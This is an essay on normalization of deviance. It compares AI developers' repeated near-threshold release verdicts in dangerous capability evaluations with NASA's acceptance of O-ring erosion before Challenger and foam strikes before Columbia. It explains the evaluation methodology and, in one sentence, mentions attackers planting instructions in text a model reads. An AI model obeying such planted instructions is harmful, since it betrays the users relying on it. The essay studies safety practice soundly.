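# Normalization of deviance and AI models that repeatedly score just under dangerous capability thresholds

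## Capability thresholds and the idea of normalization of deviance

Normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which people come to treat departures from a standard as normal because no disaster has followed. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea to explain why NASA kept launching space shuttles despite damage to their booster seals, until Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. She later applied it to the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. The companies that build the most capable AI models now make decisions that look similar. Before releasing a model, they test whether it could help someone cause severe harm and compare the results with a capability threshold they set in advance. In several series of models, one model after another came close to such a threshold, and the developer released each after judging that it had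 not crossed. The question is whether five such releases in a row without harm would be evidence that the sixth model is safe.

Five models released without a visible catastrophe may be only weak evidence that the models were safe. Suppose, hypothetically, that all five were over the capability threshold, and that each had a 2% chance of contributing to a visible catastrophe before its successor replaced it. The chance of seeing no catastrophe would then be 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 90%, compared with 100% if all five had been harmless. If the chance were instead 50% per model, five models would pass without a catastrophe only about 3% of the time, and a clean record would be much stronger evidence of safety. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on how quickly a mistaken verdict would come to light. Even then, the record is at best indirect evidence about the sixth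 model, which is a new and usually more capable system.

### From a feared harm to a release decision

Most leading developers have published a policy on how they test for severe risks and what they will do about them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares the policies of twelve companies, nine of which set capability thresholds.

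A developer starts with a threat model, a plausible path by which an AI system could lead to catastrophe. The most common threat models involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The developer then works out what a model would have to be able to do to make that path possible, and sets this as the capability threshold, the level of ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind calls its threshold a "Critical Capability Level" and defines it as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause the harm. OpenAI has two levels, "High" and "Critical". In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it can give novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. One way it can reach "Critical" is by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

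Developers then use dangerous capability evaluations to test whether a model has reached the threshold. The threshold describes what people could do with the model's help, and no company can check that by letting novices build weapons, so developers test substitutes. They compare novices working with and without a model, see whether the model can automate part of the work of acquiring a pathogen, or score its answers to questions about laboratory biology. Seven of the twelve policies commit developers to drawing out a model's full ability in these tests, since testing only part of that ability would understate the danger.

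If the developer concludes that a model has reached a threshold, it has to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) against theft and restrict what users can do with the model. OpenAI commits to not deploying a model that reaches its High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and at its Critical threshold it also requires safeguards during development. Nine policies provide for withholding a release if protections fall short, and eight provide for stopping development. These requirements don't apply if the developer concludes that the model is below the threshold. The developer gives its conclusion and reasons in a system card, the report it publishes with the model.

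The step from test results to verdict is important and requires more judgment than any other. The threshold is usually a sentence about novices or experts, while the result is usually a set of scores, so somebody has to decide whether the scores mean the threshold has been met. Microsoft says it prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible. xAI and Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, rely on benchmark numbers instead, which makes the verdict easier to check but leaves open whether the benchmark measures the right thing.

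The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. A company that follows the Code will therefore always have a tier above its newest model, so it is normal for a model to be below one. It is more informative to know how far below the tier the model is and what evidence supports that estimate.

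### One test and three models

In a hypothetical example, a developer has a test of 100 tasks relevant to making a biological weapon. It sets the capability threshold at 70% of tasks solved. It also sets an alert threshold at 50%, as a warning that a model may soon reach the capability threshold. Over two years, the developer tests three models.

| Model | Score | 95% margin of error | Points below the threshold |
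|---|---|---|---|
| First | 52% | 42% to 62% | 18 |
| Second | 61% | 51% to 71% | 9 |
| Third | 68% | 59% to 77% | 2 |

All three models score above the alert threshold but below 70%, yet the verdict "not crossed" means something different for each. The first model's whole margin of error lies below 70%, so the developer can issue a rule-out, which states with reasons that the model has not reached the threshold. The second model's margin just reaches 70%, so a careful developer would want some further reason before ruling it out, perhaps that the model kept failing at a step no novice could manage alone.

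The third model's score is a near-threshold result, one so close to the threshold that the verdict depends on judgement or measurement error. A model that would solve exactly 70% of such tasks in the long run would score 68% or lower in more than a third of tests of this size. Either of two responses can be reasonable. The developer may still argue for a rule-out, but it must then use other evidence to show that the model is below the threshold. Or it may make a precautionary designation, which applies the threshold's safeguards because the developer cannot exclude a crossing, without finding that the model crossed.

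Real cases are messier, because developers run many tests and rarely tie a threshold to a single score. But even in this simple example, an evaluator can use the wrong baseline. They can compare the third model's 68% with the 70% standard, or with the 61% scored by an earlier model that caused no trouble after its release. By the second comparison, the new model only modestly exceeds what experience has shown to be tolerable. People can reason this way without being dishonest, and Vaughan found NASA's engineers doing something very similar.

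### Managers as amoral calculators

After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission reported that engineers at the company that made the shuttle's boosters had objected to launching in the cold. It also reported that NASA managers, under schedule pressure, had gone ahead and broken rules about passing safety concerns up the hierarchy. Diane Vaughan at first expected to find that the managers were what scholars of organisational crime call "amoral calculators", people who know that an act is illegal or dangerous, weigh the gain against the likely penalty, and proceed if the gain is larger.

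Vaughan acknowledges in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that real cases support the model. Executives in the American heavy electrical industry admitted they had known their price-fixing was illegal, and Ford's executives compared in writing the cost of redesigning the Pinto with a figure for the lives accidents would take. But she also cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies in which the researcher found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two.

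Vaughan chose Challenger because she wanted an example of misconduct by an organisation that did not seek profit. From the commission's report, she told Columbia Magazine for *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, it "looked like you had amoral, calculating managers". But in the thirteenth month of the project, she found that the three most controversial alleged rule violations had all complied with NASA's rules, which undermined that reading (Vaughan, 2004, *Theorizing disaster*).

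Much of the misunderstanding came from vocabulary. Members of the commission were angry that a manager had "waived" a launch constraint, because they thought this meant he had ignored it. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review and that the rules allowed an exception. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, saw "acceptable risk" on the booster charts and compared flying the shuttle to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same phrase on the charts for other shuttle parts. NASA required its engineers to decide before every launch whether the remaining risks were acceptable, and the phrase showed that they had done so.

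Vaughan concluded that "conformity, not deviance" caused the disaster. The "deviance" in "normalization of deviance" is how outsiders saw the decisions, and how the people who made them came to see them after the accident. At the time, those people believed they were doing their jobs properly, and they were, according to NASA's own procedures.

### How the unacceptable became acceptable

Vaughan explains the drift by three things acting together, and holds that no one of them would have been enough.

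Vaughan uses the term *the production of culture* for the way a working group builds a shared belief about what is safe. The shuttle's design specifications allowed no damage to the booster seals. When damage appeared, engineers first treated it as a sign of danger. They analysed it, found a cause, calculated that the seal could tolerate that much and more, and reclassified the damage as an acceptable risk. The shuttle's next successful flight supported the calculation, which the group then used as a precedent for judging further damage. Vaughan found that this sequence repeated over years, and that each decision was defensible given the one before. She thinks the group would have had a strong enough signal to question its belief if the damage had come all at once, or on every flight from one evident cause.

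NASA had other kinds of signals, which Vaughan (2006), in *Changing NASA*, sorts by why they failed to alarm anyone. Mixed signals were bad flights followed by good ones, which led engineers to believe they had fixed the problem. Weak signals came from circumstances so unusual that a repeat seemed unlikely. Routine signals came so often that people saw them as the machine's normal behaviour.

*The culture of production* explains why the group kept going when doubts grew. NASA had won approval for the shuttle by promising Congress frequent flights and income from carrying satellites, and meeting cost and schedule became part of what everyone assumed good work meant. Vaughan argues that this pressure shaped which problems looked serious to engineers and managers alike, before anyone consciously weighed them. Her account differs from the familiar one, in which managers put schedule before safety.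 One booster manager told her that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on the seals. If a parachute failed, the booster sank and NASA lost money, whereas eroding seals had no serious economic consequences. People who had followed every rule also felt sure that they had done all they could for safety.

Neither of these explains why nobody outside the group stepped in. Vaughan's third term, *structural secrecy*, describes how an organisation's structure hides how serious a problem is from those with the power to act. The damage was widely known, but the people at the top depended on the working group's reading of it, so a review system designed to challenge the group's judgement ended up ratifying it. In the reviews before each launch, thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level shrank to two pages and ten minutes at the highest, and the ambiguities dropped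 out. NASA's internal safety staff relied on the agency for money and authority, while the external safety panel was independent but inspected only at long intervals.

By the time of each accident, the burden of proof had reversed. Engineers normally had to show that it was safe to fly, but in the final discussions about Challenger and Columbia, managers asked worried engineers to show that it was unsafe. The Challenger engineers said afterwards that they had not had the data to convince NASA. Vaughan points out that, with hindsight, they did have it. After the accident, two investigators compared temperature with booster damage across all the launches and found a clear link with cold, but the working group had never charted the two together. The burden of proof can reverse in the same way with a capability threshold. A developer that releases a model because nobody has shown that it crosses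 the threshold has not ruled out the dangerous capability, even if it says it has.

### How far the theory reaches

The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Fines and dismissals might deter an amoral calculator, but they do little to change people who believe they are acting correctly, and Vaughan argued that newcomers in the same posts would have faced the same forces. Evidence of calculation appears, if at all, in private documents where managers admit a danger they deny in public, whereas normalization can be visible in the official record, as a series of sincere, well-argued decisions in which each relies on the one before. A series of system cards is a record of that kind, though far less extensive than the archive of more than 122,000 pages that Vaughan had for NASA.

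In *System Effects*, Vaughan applies the idea beyond spacecraft, with examples including drug use in professional athletics and Enron. She writes that when a first decision is followed by success, or just by no obvious failure, it sets a precedent that later decisions build on. The people who made the first decision become committed to their course as others learn of it, and newcomers who object are told that this is how things are done here.

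That breadth is also a weakness. In *Theorizing disaster* Vaughan calls the gradual acceptance of anomalies "part of all change", and if she is right, finding it in an organisation does not by itself show that the organisation is heading for disaster. Engineers often accept a surprising result after analysis and turn out to be right, but those cases get little attention. Vaughan worked backwards from accidents, and she warns that investigators who know the outcome tend to notice only the bad decisions that led to it. Roger Boisjoly, the contractor's engineer who had fought hardest against the Challenger launch, had a different objection, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." He has a point, since some engineers did see the danger and speak up, and a theory of shared belief explains their behaviour less well than that of the colleagues who agreed to launch.

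Writers have applied the phrase to AI since 2025, some of them in a different sense. In December of that year, the security researcher Johann Rehberger used it to describe companies that let AI systems take consequential actions based on unreliable output and that drop human checks because "it worked last time". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted this passage with approval in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger is worried about misplaced trust in a model's output, above all when an attacker has planted instructions in the text the model reads. With near-threshold results, the concern is instead a developer's trust in its own earlier verdicts.

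## Challenger: how O-ring erosion came to be accepted, 1977 to 1986

Over nine years, NASA increasingly trusted its earlier judgments about the shuttle's booster seals, and documents survive from nearly every step. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) collected the memos, the test results and the charts that engineers presented before each launch.

### A joint that opened when it should have closed

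Each shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, made each one in steel segments, which crews stacked at the launch site. Three "field joints" held the segments of a booster together, and another joint attached the nozzle. In a field joint, a tongue around the rim of the upper segment fitted into a U-shaped slot in the rim of the lower one. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the joint. The ring nearer the fuel was the primary seal and the other was its backup. *Representation and Misrepresentation*, from the Online Ethics Center, compares the arrangement to nested coffee cups with snug rings between them, except that the rings had to hold back gas at about 1,000 pounds per square inch (psi).

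Thiokol packed the space in front of the rings with heat-resistant putty. At ignition, the pressure was supposed to drive the putty forward and compress the air ahead of it, and the compressed air would push the primary ring into the gap and close it. According to the Presidential Commission, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings.

The first sign of trouble came in 1977, when engineers filled a steel motor case with water at about one and a half times the motor's operating pressure. The tongue and slot of the joint bent apart by up to 0.052 inch, although Thiokol had calculated that pressure would push them together. As a result, they squeezed the O-rings less when the rings had to seal. Engineers called this joint rotation. Thiokol did not think it would cause significant problems and scheduled no further tests of it.

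Engineers at Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre that managed the boosters, strongly disagreed. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable" and recommended a redesign. He then drafted two memos that his branch chief, John Miller, signed. The first, in January 1978, warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure" if the joint was not properly shimmed. The second, a year later, called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable" and said the backup ring could separate completely from the metal it was meant to seal against. The Presidential Commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies. When Ray took the data to a seal manufacturer in 1979, its staff said the gap was larger than any they had seen and suggested considering another type of seal.

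NASA's own specialists had identified the fault and its likely consequence before the shuttle first flew. NASA responded with thicker shims and larger rings. In 1980 a certification committee asked for more, including full-scale motor firings with the fuel at temperatures from 40 to 90°F. The booster programme replied that the tests it had already done or planned were enough.

### The backup that was and was not there

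NASA labelled a part "Criticality 1" if its failure could destroy the shuttle and it had no backup. If such a part had a backup, the label was "Criticality 1R". In November 1980 NASA listed the booster joint as 1R, but acknowledged in the same entry that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal if the primary failed after the motor had reached about 40% of its maximum expected pressure. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme at the time of the accident, told the Presidential Commission that he would have classified the joint as Criticality 1 based on that wording.

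The second shuttle flight, STS-2, came back in November 1981 with the primary O-ring in one field joint eroded to a depth of 0.053 inch, or about 1.3 millimetres. NASA did not report this at the headquarters review for the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system. It remained the deepest erosion found on a primary ring in any recovered field joint, so later cases fell within a range the shuttle had already survived.

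During 1982, new tests persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about the secondary ring. On 17 December they changed the joint to Criticality 1 and listed the effect of a leak as loss of the mission, vehicle and crew. But under the shuttle's requirements, a system of this kind had to be able to end the mission safely even after a failure. NASA therefore needed either a new joint or a waiver, and it approved a waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before STS-6 launched. Two managers told the Presidential Commission that NASA had approved it so that STS-6 could fly. Michael Weeks, who signed it, denied any connection and said people in the programme had considered the booster "one of the least worrisome things we had".

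The new label changed little. Glynn Lunney, who had handled the waiver as programme manager, said he had assumed that both seals would work unless small manufacturing variations added up badly. That assumption appeared in neither the official list nor the waiver. Documents at both Thiokol and Marshall still described the joint as 1R long after the change, so the records are inconsistent about its status, although the date of the formal decision is clear. Engineers continued to use the backup ring as a reason to accept damage to the primary ring, even though NASA had officially stopped counting on the backup.

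### A margin of five thousandths of an inch

In February 1984, flight STS 41-B damaged two primary rings, one in a field joint and one in a nozzle joint. This time Thiokol filed a problem report. It had already worked out that erosion happened when hot gas passed through a hole in the putty and struck the ring as a narrow jet. It calculated that such a jet could remove at most 0.090 inch of rubber. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inch cut away had still sealed at 3,000 psi, roughly three times the pressure in the motor. Marshall concluded that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches", and on 30 March headquarters approved the next flight while accepting that some erosion might occur.

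The standard had gone from no erosion to 0.090 inch of erosion, with a margin of 0.005 inch, or less than 6%. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, described a larger margin to the Presidential Commission. He said tests had shown that a ring could lose 0.125 inch and still seal, while the deepest erosion in a field joint was 0.053 inch, "a factor of two and a half". A questioner replied that Mulloy's own pre-launch charts had relied on 0.090 and 0.095 inch.

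Mulloy was comparing the best laboratory result with the worst damage so far. Only the questioner's comparison was about what might happen on the next flight, because it set the limit in use at the time against the worst damage that engineers thought possible.

| Depth of rubber lost | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| 0.053 inch | Deepest erosion of a primary ring in a field joint (STS-2, 1981) |
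| 0.070 inch | Later calculation of the maximum possible |
| 0.090 inch | Calculated maximum used to approve flights from 1984 |
| 0.095 inch | Cut in a ring that still sealed in the laboratory |
| 0.125 inch | Deeper cut in a ring that also sealed |
| 0.171 inch | Erosion of a primary ring in a nozzle joint (STS 51-B, 1985) |

Some engineers at the time found the case weak. Keith Coates, a Marshall engineer, complained that Thiokol had not shown how well an eroded ring would seal, and he called its plans for solving the problem "very weak". George Morefield, an engineer at another contractor who had experience with the Titan rocket, told Mulloy that the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail than the Titan's, on which it was partly based. NASA headquarters ordered a formal review of the joint in April 1984, but the final response did not come until August 1985, after nine more launches.

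### Testing the seal made holes in the putty

After assembling a joint, technicians tested it by forcing air between the two rings and checking whether the pressure held. At low pressure the putty could hold back the air, so a joint with a bad primary ring might pass. At high pressure the air blew through the putty and tested the ring itself, but it also left holes that hot gas could later pass through. NASA raised the test pressure in stages from 50 to 200 psi.

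Erosion became more frequent as the leak-check pressure rose. The Presidential Commission found nozzle-joint damage on 12% of flights at 50 psi, 56% at 100 psi and 88% at 200 psi. For field joints, it counted one case of damage in the first nine flights and said that over half the missions had damage after the pressure rose to 200 psi. However, its flight-by-flight table shows field-joint damage on only six of those fifteen missions.

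Mulloy and Thiokol's Brian Russell both said they had known about the connection. The tradeoff had some logic, since a ring that cannot seal is more dangerous than one that loses a few hundredths of an inch, but it made sense only if a little erosion was harmless. The earlier judgment that erosion was acceptable had now become a reason to adopt a procedure that caused more of it.

The statistical evidence that leak-check pressure affected erosion is weaker for field joints than for nozzle joints. *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, in the National Academies' 1988 review of NASA's risk methods, analysed field-joint erosion by temperature and leak-check pressure together and found a clear effect only for temperature. The four coldest flights all came after the pressure was raised to 200 psi, so data from only two dozen launches cannot cleanly separate the two effects.

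### The cold flight and the ring that never sealed

STS 51-C launched in January 1985 with its joints at 53°F (12°C), colder than on any earlier flight. In two field joints, hot gas got past the primary ring before it had sealed, which engineers called "blow-by". Heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly found that the grease between the rings had turned jet black around more than 100 degrees of the joint's circumference. He considered this far more serious than a jet striking a ring that had already sealed because, as he told the Presidential Commission, blow-by meant the ring was burning away while it was still sealing.

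Thiokol told Marshall in February that low temperature had made blow-by more likely and that the next flight might behave the same way. It concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". By the time the matter reached headquarters two weeks later, an 18-page analysis had been cut to a single chart that didn't mention temperature. The chart listed limited exposure and redundancy as the reasons for accepting the risk and cited the approval granted after 41-B. So the decision relied on a backup that NASA had stopped counting on in 1982 and on a precedent involving a different kind of damage.

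Thiokol then measured how well a compressed ring sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In a launch, whether the joint sealed depended on the first 0.6 seconds after ignition. Russell told Marshall in August that the secondary ring should seal if needed in the first 0.17 seconds, but would have only a slight chance of sealing after 0.33 seconds.

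By then, engineers had also opened the left nozzle joint from STS 51-B, which had flown in April. The primary O-ring had eroded by 0.171 inch and had never sealed. The secondary had eroded by 0.032 inch but held. The launch was warm, with the joints at 75°F, so cold could not fully explain the erosion.

The 0.171 figure was almost twice the calculated maximum of 0.090. Mulloy explained to the Presidential Commission that 0.090 was the most a ring could lose if it sealed. If a ring did not seal, gas could keep flowing past and burning the rubber, and the calculation did not cover that case. NASA had been using the limit as evidence that the joint would seal, although the limit applied only if it did.

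Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that the result should have made him doubt the field-joint analysis too. He answered that NASA had checked the failed nozzle joint at only 100 psi, so the putty could have hidden a ring that could not seal. A check at 200 psi, which NASA already used on the field joints, would have revealed it. This plausibly explained the failure on 51-B, but it did not rule out other reasons a ring might fail to seal, including cold, which Thiokol's tests had just pointed to.

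Each launch depended on six field joints, and a serious leak in any one of them could destroy the shuttle. Yet the same history could look reassuring in a NASA chart of the boosters' record. The chart lists erosion of the primary ring in only 6 of 171 field joints and states that all of those rings still sealed effectively. It describes the erosion of the secondary ring as "only 1/4 of the estimated safe depth".

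### A constraint waived for every flight

In July 1985, Mulloy and a Marshall committee responded to 51-B by placing a launch constraint on the shuttle. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint stood until engineers fixed the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy could also waive the constraint, and he did so for each of the next six flights.

Mulloy told the Presidential Commission that before each launch he asked whether the latest damage was "within our experience base", NASA's term for the range of anomalies the shuttle had already survived. He needed only a reason to think the damage would be no worse than before, which was a much easier test than the reason Marshall's written definition required to think it would not happen again. Under that approach, a new kind of damage is alarming only the first time, because once the shuttle has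 survived it, it is part of the experience base.

The constraint arose from the nozzle joint, and Marshall did not record a similar one for field joints. Headquarters heard about the failed ring at a review on 2 July, but neither Jesse Moore, who headed the shuttle programme there, nor Aldrich knew about the constraint or the waivers. On 19 August, however, Marshall and Thiokol managers briefed headquarters officials in detail on all the erosion to date. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" but concluded that it was safe to continue flying if every joint passed the 200 psi check. The Presidential Commission thought the history they presented was enough to require corrective action before the next flight.

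In December, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, although engineers were still looking for a fix. When the Commission asked Russell why he proposed this, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's last launch, someone at Marshall entered the problem as closed. Mulloy said this was a mistake and that he had rejected the request. The reviewers for that launch, STS 51-L, therefore saw no open constraint, and the flight went ahead without a recorded waiver.

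### The engineers who objected

Vaughan's account depends on the people involved sincerely believing that the joint was an acceptable risk. At least one of them had stopped believing it by 31 July 1985, when Boisjoly sent a memo to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. Boisjoly wrote that the company had "mistakenly accepted" that it could fly "without fear of failure", and that 51-B had changed this. He thought that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and the result could be "loss of human life". He asked for a dedicated team to solve the problem.

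Lund announced a task force three weeks later, but it struggled to get help from the rest of the company. Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, began a progress report in October with the word "HELP!" He also told colleagues that Thiokol should not ship any more motors until it had fixed the joint. He later told the Presidential Commission that he had raised this, but "unfortunately, not to the right people."

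So not everyone thought the joint was safe, but the dissent was narrower than the memo suggests when read alone. Boisjoly, NASA's fiercest critic on this issue, asked for a team to fix the joint but did not call in the memo for NASA to ground the shuttle in the meantime. He later told the Presidential Commission that tests showed the secondary ring staying in contact during the first 0.17 seconds, and called this his "comfort basis" for flying under normal circumstances. By "normal" he meant conditions within the existing data, so he had accepted flights that resembled earlier ones.

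The forecast for 28 January led Thiokol's engineers to recommend, on the night before the launch, against flying below 53°F. That was the temperature of the coldest previous flight, and no test had established it as a safe limit. The limit was sensible but awkward to defend, because the flight at 53°F had also produced the worst blow-by in a field joint. Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation after a private discussion. According to the Online Ethics Center, a Thiokol vice president then read out a rationale for launching from a handwritten list, and NASA accepted it without probing.

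Challenger launched the next morning with its joints at 31°F (about −1°C). Hot gas leaked through a field joint of the right booster, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight.

### What 24 successful flights could prove

Before that morning, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. The evidence this provides is easiest to calculate if every flight had the same chance of disaster, p, and the flights were independent of each other. The chance of 24 successes in a row is then (1 − p)^24. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run of successes would happen only 5% of the time:

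(1 − p)^24 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117.

The record was therefore compatible with a loss rate as high as about one flight in nine. NASA would have needed 299 flights without a loss to lower that upper bound to 1%.

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 flights, while some working engineers put it at about one in 100, according to Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. Establishing management's figure from flight experience alone would take about 300,000 flights without a loss. Feynman also cites a range safety officer who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 launches of solid-fuel rockets. He thought a failure rate of one in 50 per rocket was more reasonable for mature designs, which means about one in 25 for a shuttle with two boosters. At that rate, NASA would still have had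 a 38% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a booster disaster.

Feynman argued, however, that if the danger was substantial, flights would show near failures long before there were enough losses to measure, and that NASA could use these near failures to estimate the risk. The damaged O-rings were data of this kind. But Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, says in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) that "statistics don't count for anything."

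### Why the flights did not share the same risk

The calculation above also assumes that the 25th flight was like the first 24, but it was 22 degrees colder than any of them. The night before the launch, managers and engineers looked at a plot of the flights with damaged field joints, arranged by temperature. The most damage was at 53°F, but the next most was at 75°F, and the points formed a rough U with no obvious trend.

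The plot left out every flight without damage, on the view that these flights gave no information about the effect of temperature. Including them shows that damage was much more common on the colder flights. The Presidential Commission counted damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of twenty at 66°F or above. (The correct figure is three of nineteen, because one of the twenty lost its boosters at sea and nobody could inspect them.) If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250.

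People who looked only at the damaged flights may have missed the temperature trend because of one extra damaged ring on one warm flight. In *Challenger*, a teaching note from the University of Waterloo, Cherry wonders whether they would have drawn the right conclusion if the flight at 75°F had damaged one ring instead of two.

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), whose introduction Cherry reprints, the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley worked out what a proper analysis would have shown before the launch. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an event change with another quantity. In Simonoff's (1999) version, each additional degree Fahrenheit cuts the odds of damage to a ring by 11%, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 19%. The University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* fits the same curve and gets an 82% chance of damage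 at each field joint at 31°F. The same formula gives 26% at 53°F and about 5% at 70°F.

A damaged primary ring might still seal the joint, and if it didn't, the secondary ring might. Dalal and his colleagues therefore also estimated the probability of catastrophic failure. They put it at at least 13% at 31°F, compared with about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. Their estimate for that morning can exceed the 11.7% bound from the flight record because the bound applies only to flights like those that produced it.

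These figures are still extrapolations to temperatures far below any in the data. The National Academies estimated a 95% chance of erosion at each joint at 31°F, with an interval from about 50% to 100%. Its committee could not estimate the probability of the last step, the failure of an eroded secondary ring, because this had never happened before Challenger. Nobody could have known in January 1986 that the launch would fail, but the data were good enough to show that earlier successes were weak evidence about a launch at that temperature and that waiting for a warmer day would reduce the risk.

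### Feynman's objection to the safety factor

Feynman thought officials had made a more basic mistake than choosing a bad plot. They had noted that the erosion on 51-C reached only a third of the ring's radius, whereas in an experiment a ring had not failed until it was cut a full radius deep. They said this gave them "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared the ring to a bridge built to carry a certain load. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the bridge has no safety factor of three, even if it has not collapsed, because the design did not allow for any crack. He argued that erosion likewise "was a clue that something was wrong" and could not be evidence of safety.

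He also looked at the mathematical model used to predict erosion. Its formula for rubber loss came from fitting a curve to data on a similar material, and some of the data points were twice or half the curve's value. This scatter alone meant that erosion could well be twice as deep as predicted. In March 1984 Marshall had told headquarters that the analysis behind the 0.090 inch maximum was conservative, but a margin of less than 6% offers little protection if the formula can be wrong by a factor of two.

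Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next, is less convincing than the bridge example. A player of Russian roulette knows that the gun is loaded, but most of NASA's managers thought they had tests and calculations showing that erosion would stop in time. The danger is much easier to see after the accident. The bridge example does not depend on hindsight, because an engineer could have made the same argument in 1981, when the first eroded ring came back from a flight that had landed safely.

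Feynman found a similar drift in the shuttle's main engines. The original rule allowed an engine to run for only half as long as two test engines had run without failure. When cracks appeared in the turbine blades, NASA gave up this factor of two and set the blades' limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which it had found the earliest crack. It then stopped counting cracks as failures and counted only broken blades. Feynman conceded that cracks might grow slowly enough for this to be safe, and a new blade design seemed to have stopped the cracking. On Challenger's last flight, all three main engines worked perfectly.

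## Columbia: foam strikes, and experiments on how people read near misses

After the Challenger accident, NASA took 32 months to redesign and requalify its boosters. It then flew 87 missions over almost 15 years before it lost a second shuttle, Columbia. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and punched a hole in the front edge of its left wing. Foam loss had been a problem since the first shuttle flight. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered through the hole and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

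### A tank that was meant to shed nothing

The shuttle's external tank held liquid oxygen at −297°F and liquid hydrogen at −423°F. Without insulation, thick ice would have formed on the tank and could have broken off during launch and hit the orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew. So the manufacturer sprayed most of the tank with an inch or two of foam. Workers sculpted thicker pieces by hand over some fittings, including two "bipod ramps" at the forward attachment between the tank and the orbiter.

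NASA's written requirements did not allow any debris, including this foam, to leave the critical zone of the tank, except for material that normally wore away in the heat of ascent. Because the designers expected only tiny impacts, they required the orbiter's heat protection to withstand no more than 0.006 foot-pounds of energy, roughly that of a US penny dropped from one foot. The protection consisted mostly of fragile tiles, with reinforced carbon-carbon panels along the front edges of the wings.

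On the shuttle's first flight, in April 1981, debris did so much damage to Columbia that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have had trouble clearing the flight if they had known about the debris the external tank would shed. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), debris damaged the orbiter on every flight, and foam was probably responsible for most of the hits. Photographs show foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with available imagery. On average, an orbiter landed with 143 marks in its tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across.

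The bipod ramps shed some of the largest pieces of foam. The left ramp lost foam on 7 of the 72 flights with good enough pictures to tell, or about 10%. At that rate, it would have lost foam on about 11 of the shuttle's 113 missions. Five of the seven known cases were on Columbia, so the Board at first suspected that NASA had missed an obvious trend. It concluded that Columbia probably had more known cases because NASA had usable pictures of the ramp from more of its flights, 26 of 28 compared with 14 of 30 for Discovery.

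### From safety anomaly to maintenance job

NASA could declare a surprise of this kind an "In-Flight Anomaly", which required a named part of the organisation to resolve the problem before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the shuttle or crew. NASA declared one for each of the first three bipod foam losses it noticed.

| Flight | Foam lost from the left bipod ramp | How NASA dealt with it |
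|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | A piece 19 by 12 inches | Closed the anomaly after repairing the orbiter |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | Part of a gap up to 28 inches across | Closed it after blaming trapped gas and making vent holes |
| STS-50, June 1992 | A piece about 26 by 10 inches | One office accepted the risk, another found no safety issue |
| STS-52, October 1992 | A corner 8 by 4 inches | Did not notice until 2003 |
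| STS-62, March 1994 | A piece 1 by 3 inches | Did not notice until 2003 |
| STS-112, October 2002 | A piece 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Assigned an "action" instead of an anomaly |

After STS-7, NASA repaired the damage to the orbiter but did not fix the foam that had caused it. The paperwork closing the anomaly described the tile repairs, and the documents for the next launch did not mention any correction to the foam. This made some sense if the foam only created repair work. NASA had expected from the beginning to replace tiles after flights and had budgeted for it, so foam damage fitted into an existing maintenance task. By the early 1990s, NASA was calling foam a "turnaround" issue, meaning it affected how long an orbiter needed between flights.

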